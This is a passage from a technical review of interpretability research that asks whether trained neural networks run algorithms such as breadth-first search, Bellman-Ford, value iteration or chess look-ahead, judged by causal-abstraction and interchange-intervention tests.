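Veličković and colleagues trained graph networks on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together. At each step, the network took in the current state, passed messages and decoded the next state, which included a reachability bit, a distance and a predecessor for every node. Part of the decoded state then became input for the next step. Training used graphs with 20 nodes and penalised errors at every step. Averaged over all steps, the best network predicted the right predecessor for 97% of nodes on new graphs of that size, 91% on graphs with 100 nodes and 75% on graphs with 1,500.

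A network can reach right answers through wrong intermediate states. On 20-node graphs, one attention-based network correctly predicted the final reachability of 99.9% of nodes, but its accuracy averaged over all steps was only 93.3%. Veličković and colleagues warn that last-step accuracy doesn't indicate how faithfully a network follows the algorithm, and that a network can raise its average by stopping late. They therefore also plot accuracy at each step. On such a plot, a network that marks every node as reachable at every step would score badly at first and improve as the algorithm reaches more nodes.

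In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to thirty textbook algorithms, including depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, and called the intermediate states hints. All correct sorting algorithms return the same list, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from the others. The hints are coarser than the textbook steps because the benchmark leaves out loops that a parallel network can replace with a single step over all the items. A network that matched the hints perfectly would therefore run a compressed version of the algorithm.

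The benchmark trains networks on inputs with 16 items and tests them on inputs with 64. One type of message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks with 16 items, but averaged 45% with 64. A network that had learned the exact update rules would have scored as well on the larger inputs.

Hint training also shares a weakness with probes, since a decoder can read the right state from activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Feeding the decoded hints back in makes this less likely, but these networks also pass their own activations from step to step, and those could carry a second copy of the state. We could test whether the network uses the hints by changing one before it goes back in, for instance by clearing C's reachability bit, and checking whether the next state changes as it would in the algorithm.

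The decoder may also compute the hint itself. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) noticed this possibility when they worked out which weights would make a graph attention network run Bellman-Ford. In the standard design, road lengths affect how much attention a node pays to each neighbour but not the values it collects, so the network has no obvious place to add up distances. Trained networks did well anyway. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the network got information about the lengths through the attention weights, or that the decoder, which also receives the lengths, computed the distances.

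Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, looked for the steps of insertion sort in the benchmark's standard network. Insertion sort is not a search algorithm, but the benchmark treats a list as a graph and trains on it in the same way. They applied the decoder for the final answer to the network's activations after every step, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. Insertion sort finished at step 14 on five lists and at step 15 on the rest. The network's activations already decoded to a fully sorted list after step 4 for 32 of the lists, and after step 10 for 52. The network's hint predictions were poor throughout, which suggests that it had learned some other way to sort. The paper's loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark, so longer training might have helped.

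They then built a network that converts each node's activations to one of a fixed set of states after every step, and carries forward only these states and the numbers being sorted. This leaves little room for a second record. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128. But without an extra training signal about the state of the inner loop, it failed even on lists of 16.

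Hints may not be necessary for good answers. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reports that networks trained without hints perform competitively with hint-trained ones, though we can't tell from good answers alone which algorithm produced them.

### An architecture for value iteration

Researchers can also build the algorithm's structure into the network. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) does this for maps made of squares. The network has a value map with one number per square and updates it by the rule

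V_new(s) = the largest, over the moves m, of Σ [p_m(r) · R(r) + q_m(r) · V_old(r)],

where the sum runs over the squares r near s. R is a map of rewards that another part of the network produces, and training sets the weights p and q. The network repeats the update a fixed number of times. With suitable weights and rewards, each update is a sweep of value iteration, with rewards in place of costs.

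With other weights, the same architecture can compute something other than value iteration. If every q is zero, the old value map has no effect, so each update produces the same map of nearby rewards and repeating it changes nothing. The part that produces R could also do some of the path-finding before the first update. The 2016 paper claims only that the module "has the capability of performing an approximate VI computation".

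*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a trained network of this type often gets trapped in local minima of its value function and stops moving. Correct value iteration would not fail this way, because every entry in a finished map of distances, except the goal's, has a lower one next to it.

The failure shows that the network lacks the right distances, but it may still run value iteration on the wrong problem. Its weights also encode every move as available from every square. If the network plans a route through a wall, the agent will get stuck even if every sweep is correct. To test the sweeps separately, we could set one entry of the value map by hand and compare the next map with the result of a Bellman update that uses the network's own moves and rewards. The architecture makes this easy because we know where each entry should be.

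### Ten parameters that run Bellman-Ford

For Bellman-Ford, there is a proof that certain training results force a network to run the algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, start with a network that has only five parameters and computes

new value of v = ReLU(w · min ReLU(a · x_u + b · length(u, v) + c) + d),

where the minimum runs over v's neighbours u and v itself. This is a step of Bellman-Ford if wa = wb = 1 and wc + d = 0. They prove that a small enough error on eight tiny graphs, each with one or two roads, forces these equations to hold approximately. The network is then approximately right on every graph.

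A larger network could fit the training graphs in many more ways, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every non-zero parameter. A network with L layers that learns K steps of Bellman-Ford, using small m-layer networks inside each layer, needs at least mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, which is ten when all three numbers are 2. If the penalised loss is close enough to its minimum, the network performs K steps on any graph, with a proportionally small error. The guarantee also covers starting tables that Bellman-Ford would never produce, so it still holds when we edit the table between passes.

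Gradient descent can't minimise the number of non-zero parameters directly, so the experiments used a penalty on the total size of the parameters instead. A two-step network trained with this penalty was run three times in a row to get six steps. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, its test error was 0.004, compared with 0.095 for a network trained without the penalty.

He and colleagues repeated this training and looked for the ten parameters. Their two-layer network had 18,240 connections between neurons. To find the important ones, they made a corrupted copy of each test graph by setting all road lengths to zero and swapping the starting values of the source and the other nodes. They then used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection carried its value from the corrupted run. Their method, MINAR, adds the highest-scoring connections one at a time, each together with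 a complete path through it from input to output.

The trained network contained a circuit of ten connections, as the theory predicted. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error above 21,000. Networks trained from four other random starts contained circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

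The circuit shrank during training. The full network did well on large graphs after about 1,000 rounds, when the circuit still needed 73 connections. The circuit needed 31 after 2,000 rounds and ten by 3,000. A search for variables in single neurons could therefore fail early in training and succeed later, although the network's answers had hardly changed.

In another version, He and colleagues left out the zero-length road from each node to itself, so the built-in minimum no longer included the node's own value. The network learned to make that comparison with ReLU instead, using

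min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

If x is 5 and y is 3, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. If x is 3 and y is 5, it gives 3 − 0 = 3. This circuit had 17 connections.

Keeping or removing a circuit is a different test from an interchange intervention, but this circuit has only ten parameters, so we can work out what a swap would do. In the solution that Nerem and colleagues describe, the first layer stores distances multiplied by a positive number, and the second layer undoes the scaling before it adds the length of the next road. If we copied one node's first-layer value from another run, the second layer would use it just as Bellman-Ford would. To extend this conclusion from the circuit to the full network, we would still have to check that the other 18,230 connections don't matter after a swap.

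### Reachability as a threshold on distance

He and colleagues also trained the network mentioned earlier, which learned distance and reachability together but computed reachability from its distance value. They trained it on two steps of each algorithm, with a separate input for each task. The distance input was 0 at the source and 1,000 everywhere else, and the reachability input was 1 at the source and 0 everywhere else. The network predicted reachability perfectly on 300 test graphs with up to 200 nodes.

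Its circuit had eleven connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. The reachability output was

−0.2927 · n + 2.6463,

where n is a neuron that represents the distance. A positive output means "reachable", so the circuit applies a threshold at n = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. Breadth-first search ignores road lengths, but this output depends on them. He and colleagues call the shortcut "invisible even to a large out-of-distribution test set".

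We can't read 9.04 as a distance, because the paper doesn't give the neuron's scale. If the neuron's value n is c times the distance, the threshold lies at a distance of 9.04/c, which is about 9 if c is 1 and about 18 if c is 0.5. To find c, we could run the network on a few graphs and compare n with the known distances. Even without knowing c, we can infer that the formula fails on some inputs. Nodes that the search hasn't reached keep the placeholder distance of 1,000 and get the label "unreachable", so the threshold must be below 1,000. The formula would then mislabel a reachable node at the end of a single road longer than the threshold but shorter than 1,000.

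Other tests would expose the shortcut even if we didn't know the scale. The predictions below follow from the formula and are not results from the paper. In each case, breadth-first search using its own reachability bits would mark node v as reachable.

| Test | Separate reachability bits | Threshold on distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lengthen the only road to v beyond the threshold | Reachable | Unreachable |
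| Copy n at v from a run in which v was unreachable | Reachable | Unreachable |
| Mark different sources in the two inputs, with only the source in the reachability input connected to v | Reachable | Unreachable |

The second test is an interchange intervention. If distance and reachability were separate variables, copying the distance would change only the distance output. Under the formula, it would change both outputs. These predictions are more certain for the circuit than for the full network. The circuit's reachability accuracy was 98.3%, so other connections in the full network must have affected some of the answers, and they might also correct some of the errors on long roads.

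An interchange test of reachability alone could miss the shortcut. Suppose we match the network's distance values to the bits in the one-bit version of breadth-first search, treating small values as 1 and large ones as 0. As long as every path stays below the threshold, copying these values between runs would change the network's reachability output exactly as copying the bits would change the search's output. This match would be valid, because a node has a finite distance in Bellman-Ford exactly when the one-bit search has reached it. On such graphs the network does run the one-bit search, in a coarse sense. The shortcut refutes the stronger claims that the network keeps a separate record of reachability and that it would handle paths above the threshold correctly.

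### Building networks with a known algorithm

Interchange intervention training makes a network follow an algorithm by using swaps as training examples. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the method. The researcher chooses an alignment in advance. In the notation used for IIA, training then reduces

L_INT = average over b and s of the error between N(b, L from s) and A(b, V from s),

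along with the ordinary errors on the task. DAS keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment, whereas this method keeps the alignment fixed and adjusts the network.

One training example could be the earlier swap that raises A's entry to 4 on the seven-place map, with B as the target answer. Hint training would not include this example because no run of the algorithm on the original map produces that combination of distances.

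*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network if this loss reaches zero, and that different alignments can give different results. In practice, researchers train on a sample of swaps, so they should test the network on new ones. If they score only the final move, they should also check the intermediate value maps, for the same reason as with IIA.

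Compilers build networks without training them. *Tracr* (2023) converts programs in a human-readable language into the weights of a transformer, so we know what each part does. For *TracrBench* (2024), Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 such programs and the transformers compiled from them. They had hoped that a language model could write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and people had to write the rest. Saldyt and Kambhampati compile breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford into graph attention networks. In their Bellman-Ford network, each node's vector has one component for the distance and another for whether the search has visited the node.

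*InterpBench* (2024) combines the two methods. It trains 85 transformers to follow the circuits of compiled transformers, using a variant of interchange intervention training. The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, including some outside the circuit, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. Another transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. These networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but their designers still chose the algorithm and its location.

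### From built networks to trained ones

If a method can't find the algorithm in a network built to run it, we have good reason to distrust the method. Success is weaker evidence for the method, because built networks can be much easier to analyse than trained ones. A compiled network may give every variable its own component, so a search through single neurons could find them all. In the trained network for comparing pairs of objects, the same kind of search did much worse than a learned rotation.

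The experiments with MINAR show that the ranking of methods for finding circuits can change between networks, so a method chosen on a small network may be the wrong one for a larger network. In the two-layer Bellman-Ford network, choosing the connections with the largest weights found the ten-connection circuit, while a method based on the gradient of each weight needed twelve connections. In aเรียน larger, less sparse network that He and colleagues trained on seven graph tasks, the part shared by all the tasks had 99,712 connections. Choosing by weight was worse than the other methods on most of these tasks, while the gradient method often did better than the more elaborate ones.

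We learn less from the larger network's circuits because we can't read them by hand. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of roads with the smallest total length that connects all the nodes, had many connections in common. All three algorithms use road lengths, so we would expect this overlap if the network reused parts of its computation. But we can't infer from the overlap whether any of the shared connections carry a distance, or whether the network updates that distance as the algorithm would.

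Another problem is that even small networks can be hard to understand. ARC, an AI alignment research group, released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and failed to understand it fully. A network could pass swapping tests without being understood this well, since testing a proposed algorithm doesn't require explaining every parameter, but someone first has to think of the right algorithm to test.

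Researchers could make built networks more useful for our question by training two with the same architecture to follow different algorithms. They could use interchange intervention training to make one follow breadth-first search and the other value iteration, on maps where every road has length 1. Someone who doesn't know which is which could then try to tell the networks apart with separating tests. If the tests failed, we would have little reason to rely on them for an ordinary trained network. If the tests succeeded, we would know that they can separate these two algorithms, but an ordinary network might still run a third.

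## How well do networks trained only on answers meet the standard?

When training rewards only right answers, nobody chooses the algorithm, so researchers have to work out which algorithm to look for and where in the network to look. Several groups have tried this with networks that find paths through graphs, play Sokoban or chess, or write rhyming verse. They changed activations or attention mid-run and usually found that this affected the output. None of them copied a frontier or a value map from one run into another and checked whether the output matched what a candidate algorithm would produce after the same swap.

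### Path merging in a small transformer

Saparov and colleagues designed their training data so that shortcuts would fail. They measured the difficulty of a graph by its lookahead, the number of steps a model has to search from the start. This can be less than the distance to the goal, because a model can rule out a wrong branch as soon as it ends. If the goal is ten steps away and every other branch stops after two, a lookahead of two is enough.

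In random graphs with 41 vertices, lookaheads above six are possible but "astronomically unlikely". To build the balanced training data, a program therefore takes a chosen lookahead L and lays a chain of L links from the start to the goal. It then adds other chains of L or L + 1 links from the start, so that no wrong branch ends early. These graphs would still contain clues, because the start would be the only vertex without an incoming link and every other vertex would have exactly one. To remove the clues, the program adds a chain that leads into the start, as well as extra vertices with up to three parents and three children each. It then shuffles the vertex numbers.

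The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16, and it learned from 883 million balanced examples. It came close to perfect on test sets including random graphs and stars, in which separate chains lead out from the start. A network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on random ones. The results for the network trained on balanced graphs are good evidence that it doesn't rely on the shortcuts, but they don't show which algorithm it uses.

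To identify the network's algorithm, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a separate circuit for each of 2,000 new inputs. They set attention weights, one at a time, to zero or to a large value, and kept the weights that affected the prediction or an important weight in the last layer. For each weight they kept, they replaced vertex numbers in the input with numbers that weren't in the graph, or deleted position information, to see what the weight depended on. They then looked for chains of explained operations that led from the input to the output.

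The hypothesized algorithm was path merging, which joins sets of reachable vertices at each layer. An input counted as explained if every vertex on the path from start to goal had an unbroken sequence of merges from its own token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer. Path merging explained almost all inputs for the trained networks. The same procedure did not detect path merging in an untrained network with random weights.

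The untrained network is a useful control because a procedure with several adjustable thresholds might find merges in any network. But this control doesn't rule out other algorithms in the trained network. The analysis discarded operations that were neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, so a network could merge paths, also use a heuristic, and still count as explained. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

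The network also doesn't follow the simplest version of path merging, because many of its merges don't join the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that it had more layers than it needed, so it didn't have to learn the largest merges. A causal model of this network would need a rule for which sets each layer joins on a given input, because "each layer merges reachable sets" is too vague to predict the result of every swap.

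A swap could still test whether the network uses the sets as claimed. On the map with seven places, suppose that after some layer A's set is {A, C}, C's set is {C, G} and D's set is {D, E}. If the next layer merges A's set with C's, A's set gains G. If we first replace A's set with {A, D}, copied from a map with a road A–D in place of A–C, the next merge should use D's set, and A's set should gain E instead of G. Saparov and colleagues did not make such a swap. When they changed input tokens, they measured the effect on one attention score at a time and froze the attention patterns in the layers before it. These measurements identify what each operation depends on, but not how an altered set would develop over the remaining layers.

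The circuits also come only from successful training runs. In a separate experiment with eight-layer networks, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, each from a different random start. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the training data fell almost to zero, and using larger networks didn't solve the problem. We can't assume that the unsuccessful networks were running a weaker form of path merging.

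### Backward chaining in trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler problem, finding the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 nodes, and no node had more than two children. The prompt listed the links in shuffled order, followed by the goal leaf and the root. After training on 150,000 trees, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

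According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the network mainly works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies the upper node of each link to the token for the lower node, and copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, an attention head finds the link that leads to the node it has reached and fetches the node above it. The network has five such layers, so it can climb five links. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at other tokens and joins them. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks which children of the current node are leaves.

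Probes supported the account of the first layer. When applied to the lower node's token, they identified both ends of a link with an F1 score of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and its maximum is 1.00.

The main causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 links above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the account described most of what the heads in the first four layers did. It failed for the last two layers, and the network became confident in wrong answers after the replacement.

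These replacements should leave the answer unchanged, so a head that has no effect on the answer would pass too. A stronger test would put a different node in the same position. Suppose the root R leads to M and N, M leads to P, N leads to Q, P leads to the goal G, and Q leads to another leaf. The path is R–M–P–G, and the second layer should write P. We replace that layer's output with its output on a tree where P and Q are swapped, so the path is R–M–Q–G and the layer should write Q. In the original tree Q lies below N, so the third layer should then write N, and the network should move from R to N. The right first move is M in both trees, so copying a stored answer couldn't produce N.

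Even a perfect result on such swaps wouldn't show that the network runs breadth-first search. Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the frontier of a backward breadth-first search contains a single node at each step. A procedure that stores one node and repeatedly replaces it with its parent does the same thing. Telling the two apart would require a graph in which some node has two parents. But this network saw only trees in training, so its failure on other graphs wouldn't tell us much about how it handles trees. Moving from each node to its only parent involves no comparison of alternatives, so "backward chaining" is a better description than "search".

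### Bidirectional search in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent does have to choose between routes. Bush and colleagues propose that it uses a parallel form of bidirectional search, mainly because of how its plans develop. When they decoded the planned box moves after each internal update, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Some plans changed after a route ran into an obstacle. They also made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions. This evidence is consistent with bidirectional search, but a different procedure that gradually improves a plan could look similar. Bush and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as qualitative.

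In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the weights of another agent with nearly the same architecture. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. They found that 59 are path channels, which record future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

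In 86.3% of cases, editing the box-movement channels made the agent choose a different action from the one it was about to take. Edits based on a probe did so in 82.5% of cases.

These results show that the agent acts on its plan, but they don't show how it constructs the plan. One agent might extend routes square by square from both ends, while another might recognise a familiar layout and write out the whole route at once. Changing the plan just before the agent chooses a move would redirect both. To tell them apart, we would have to change part of an unfinished plan and see how the neighbouring squares change in the next updates.

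Taufeeque and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. Certain weights extend a route by one square per update along the channel's direction, others extend it backwards, and weaker ones handle turns. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights spread these back along the route, which erases it. To test this, they took cases where part of a plan was collapsing next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the collapse 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% of the time in the channels for the next few moves, perhaps because negative values there also help choose between competing routes. The experiment tests one part of the update rule directly, although it sets a value by hand instead of copying one from another run.

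Another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows a difference from the textbook algorithm. They placed two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. A bidirectional breadth-first search that kept distance labels and compared total lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times. The agent seems to favour the route that connects first and, if both connect at the same time, the one with the stronger activation. In ordinary play, shorter routes usually connect first, so the two rules rarely select different routes.

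The agent's planned routes also fade with distance. On a 40 × 40 board, they died out after 10 to 15 squares, whereas breadth-first search treats a square in its frontier the same however far the search has gone. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 made the routes last long enough for the agent to solve the level. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension weights in four more agents trained from different random starts, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one run. But they can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan. The evidence supports an approximate procedure that builds routes from both ends, but it isn't yet a complete causal model.

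### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Even without the tree search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

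Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions, meaning that it represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the current one. They selected positions where look-ahead seemed likely. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning first move, they kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

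For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the larger network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network, because a change that only a stronger player would notice is more likely to involve look-ahead. They then copied activations from the run on the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

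In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. When Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between these two squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. They also found 78 heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and suggest that the network uses these partly to work out the consequences of future moves. A probe identified the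 third move with 92% accuracy.

Together, these experiments give good evidence that information about the third move influences the first, but they don't establish that the network compares the values of different lines, as minimax search does. When the researchers copied activations from the altered position, they measured how much less likely the right move became, without predicting which move should replace it. A causal model of minimax would predict the first move that now has the highest backed-up value.

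Minimax needs to consider the opponent's reply, which is also missing from most of the evidence. The second move's destination did not have the outsized importance that the third's did. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. In 83% of them, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The results are weaker when the squares differ, and the researchers consider whether some of the components they found specialise in sacrifices. A network could have learned common sacrifices as patterns that include both the first and the third move. The destinations of those two moves would then depend on each other even if the network had never compared alternatives.

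*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work on the same network. Cruz reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. Considering several sequences brings it closer to tree search, which has to represent alternatives. But this doesn't establish that the network gives each sequence a value and passes those values back to the first move. Cruz also found that look-ahead varied a great deal from position to position.

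Another follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move keeps only some residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. The paper's title attributes the behaviour to learned priors that override look-ahead. If this is right, a causal model of look-ahead alone would predict the wrong final move on these puzzles, even if it described look-ahead correctly. The model would also need a variable for the learned priors and a rule for when they override look-ahead.

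### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models produce text one token at a time, but to write a rhyming couplet they must end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models prepare for the rhyme before they begin the second line. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

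Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the second line's last word from the activations at the line break. These probes did better than probes at the first word of the new line, and the advantage generally grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. To check whether this was true of text in general, they also trained probes on ordinary passages. When predicting eight tokens ahead, about the usual distance to the rhyme, those probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

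Ma and Rui then took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from one prompt's run into the other's and counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the source prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63% of cases at the most effective layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models, copying at the line break had little or no effect. Probes clearly detected the rhyme there in at least five of those models, even though the models didn't use those activations to produce it. Most of them did respond when Ma and Rui copied the activations at the last word of the first line.

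The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, but it doesn't depend on choosing the best of the model's 62 layers. Copying the line break's activations in every layer at once produced the new rhyme in 67% of cases, compared with at most 7% in the other models. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the best single-layer result. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

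This experiment comes closer to an interchange intervention than the chess experiments do, because it involves predicting the new output. However, it supports only a very simple causal model, in which a variable at the line break holds the rhyme and the last word of the next line has to match it. The variable could hold just a sound, and the network need not consider several possible words or compare their outcomes. The experiment therefore provides evidence that one network sets a constraint in advance, which is planning in a weak sense, but no evidence of search. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the network normally reads the rhyme from the line break or is influenced by it only when someone inserts a different one.

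### How the experiments compare

The last column of the table lists what each study would still need to support a claim of causal abstraction or, for the rhymes, of search.

| Study | Claimed computation | Main causal evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saparov and colleagues | Merging sets of reachable vertices | Changes to attention weights and input tokens, with an untrained network as a control | A rule for which sets merge, and swaps of the sets themselves |
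| Brinkmann and colleagues | Climbing from the goal towards the root | Replacements that should preserve the answer kept nearly all performance on paths of up to five links | Swaps that should change the answer, and an account of the last two layers on longer paths |
| Bush and colleagues | Parallel bidirectional search | Edits to the plan made the agent take longer routes | A causal test of how the plan grows |
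| Taufeeque and colleagues | Extending routes from both ends and erasing blocked ones | Edits to box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and edits at obstacles often stopped a route's collapse | Swaps between runs, and a rule for switching between boxes |
| Jenner and colleagues | Using a later move to choose the current one | Changing the third move's destination lowered the right move's log odds by 1.88 | Predictions of the replacement move, and tests of how the network compares lines |
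| Ma and Rui | Setting a rhyme before the line begins | Copying activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of cases in one model | Any test for alternatives that the model compares |

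## What can be claimed when a network follows the algorithm only part of the time?

The trained networks described so far fall short of their proposed algorithms in three ways. The evidence may cover only some of the algorithm's variables, as in the chess network, where researchers found effects of the third move but little sign of the opponent's reply. The match may hold only on some inputs, as with the tree-climbing transformer, which followed the proposed account on paths of up to five links but not on longer ones. Or the match may be close but inexact, as with the Bellman-Ford circuit, whose distances were slightly off.

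An abstraction that covers only some variables can still be exact. *Causal Abstraction* describes an operation called marginalization, which removes a variable and connects its inputs directly to the variables that depended on it. Suppose we can find the value map after the third sweep in a network, but not the maps after the first two. We can drop the earlier maps from the causal model and let the third depend directly on the roads and the goal. If every swap of the third map then changes the network's output as the smaller model predicts, the claim about that model has no error.

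The other two shortfalls both lower the IIA, and the score alone doesn't tell us which of them we are looking at.

### Average and worst-case error

Exact abstraction requires the network's translated state after an intervention to equal the algorithm's state after the matching one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the two states to differ and measure how far apart they are:

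error = the largest distance, over all inputs and interventions i, between τ(state of the network after i) and the state of the algorithm after ω(i).

If this error is at most α, the algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network with tolerance α. When α is zero, this is the exact definition. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, so someone who cares only about the final move can ignore errors in the rest of the value map.

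A bound on the worst-case error can guarantee good moves. Suppose every entry in a network's value map is within α of the algorithm's value, and the network moves to the neighbour with the lowest entry. If it picks B over A, B's entry is no higher than A's, so the algorithm's value for B is at most 2α above its value for A. These values are distances, which are whole numbers on our maps, so if α is below 1/2 the network always picks a best neighbour. An average error of 0.01 does not guarantee this, because one entry in a thousand could be wrong by 10.

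But if we only check whether the final move is right, we learn very little from the worst case, because a network that fails one swap in a million has the same worst-case error as one that fails every swap. IIA avoids this problem by averaging. It is a special case of a general definition by Geiger and colleagues, in which the researcher chooses a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean.

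Beckers and colleagues also define measures between these two. One averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. For swaps, this means scoring each source on many base inputs and reporting the lowest score. Another averages over the different ways of carrying out the same intervention. They point out that when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider the case where the heater superheats one corner and freezes the rest. Similarly, many patterns of activations may translate to "A is four moves from the goal", and we may want to give most weight to the ones that real inputs usually produce. This measure still reports the result for the worst value of the algorithm's variable, so a network that handles distances up to three well but a distance of four badly would get a bad score.

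### What an IIA of 85% can hide

Suppose a network searches correctly when the goal is at most three moves away and guesses when it is farther. A swap can mix the search states of two inputs, so we call a test shallow only if both goals are within three moves. If 70% of the tests are shallow and the guess matches the algorithm's prediction in half of the rest,

IIA = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85.

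A network that searches at every depth, but makes scattered errors in 15% of tests, gets the same score.

| Network | Shallow tests | Deep tests | IIA with 70% shallow | IIA with 20% shallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches to depth three, then guesses | 100% | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Searches at every depth with scattered errors | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The first network runs a bounded search without error, while the second runs an unbounded search unreliably. The first network's score of 85% also depends on which tests the researcher chooses, and it falls to 60% when most goals are far away. Including test pairs on which the algorithm predicts no change could raise both scores.

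Splitting the results by depth separates the two networks, but we would first have to suspect that depth matters. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise the same problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* about a score of 70%, which could come from a mostly correct account or a completely misleading one.

### Using a different causal model for different inputs

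Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They used DAS to look in each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, the separate numbers and the sums of pairs all had intermediate scores. The total had a perfect score in every layer, but the hypothesis that the network computes the total is as trivial as a causal model with only an input and an output.

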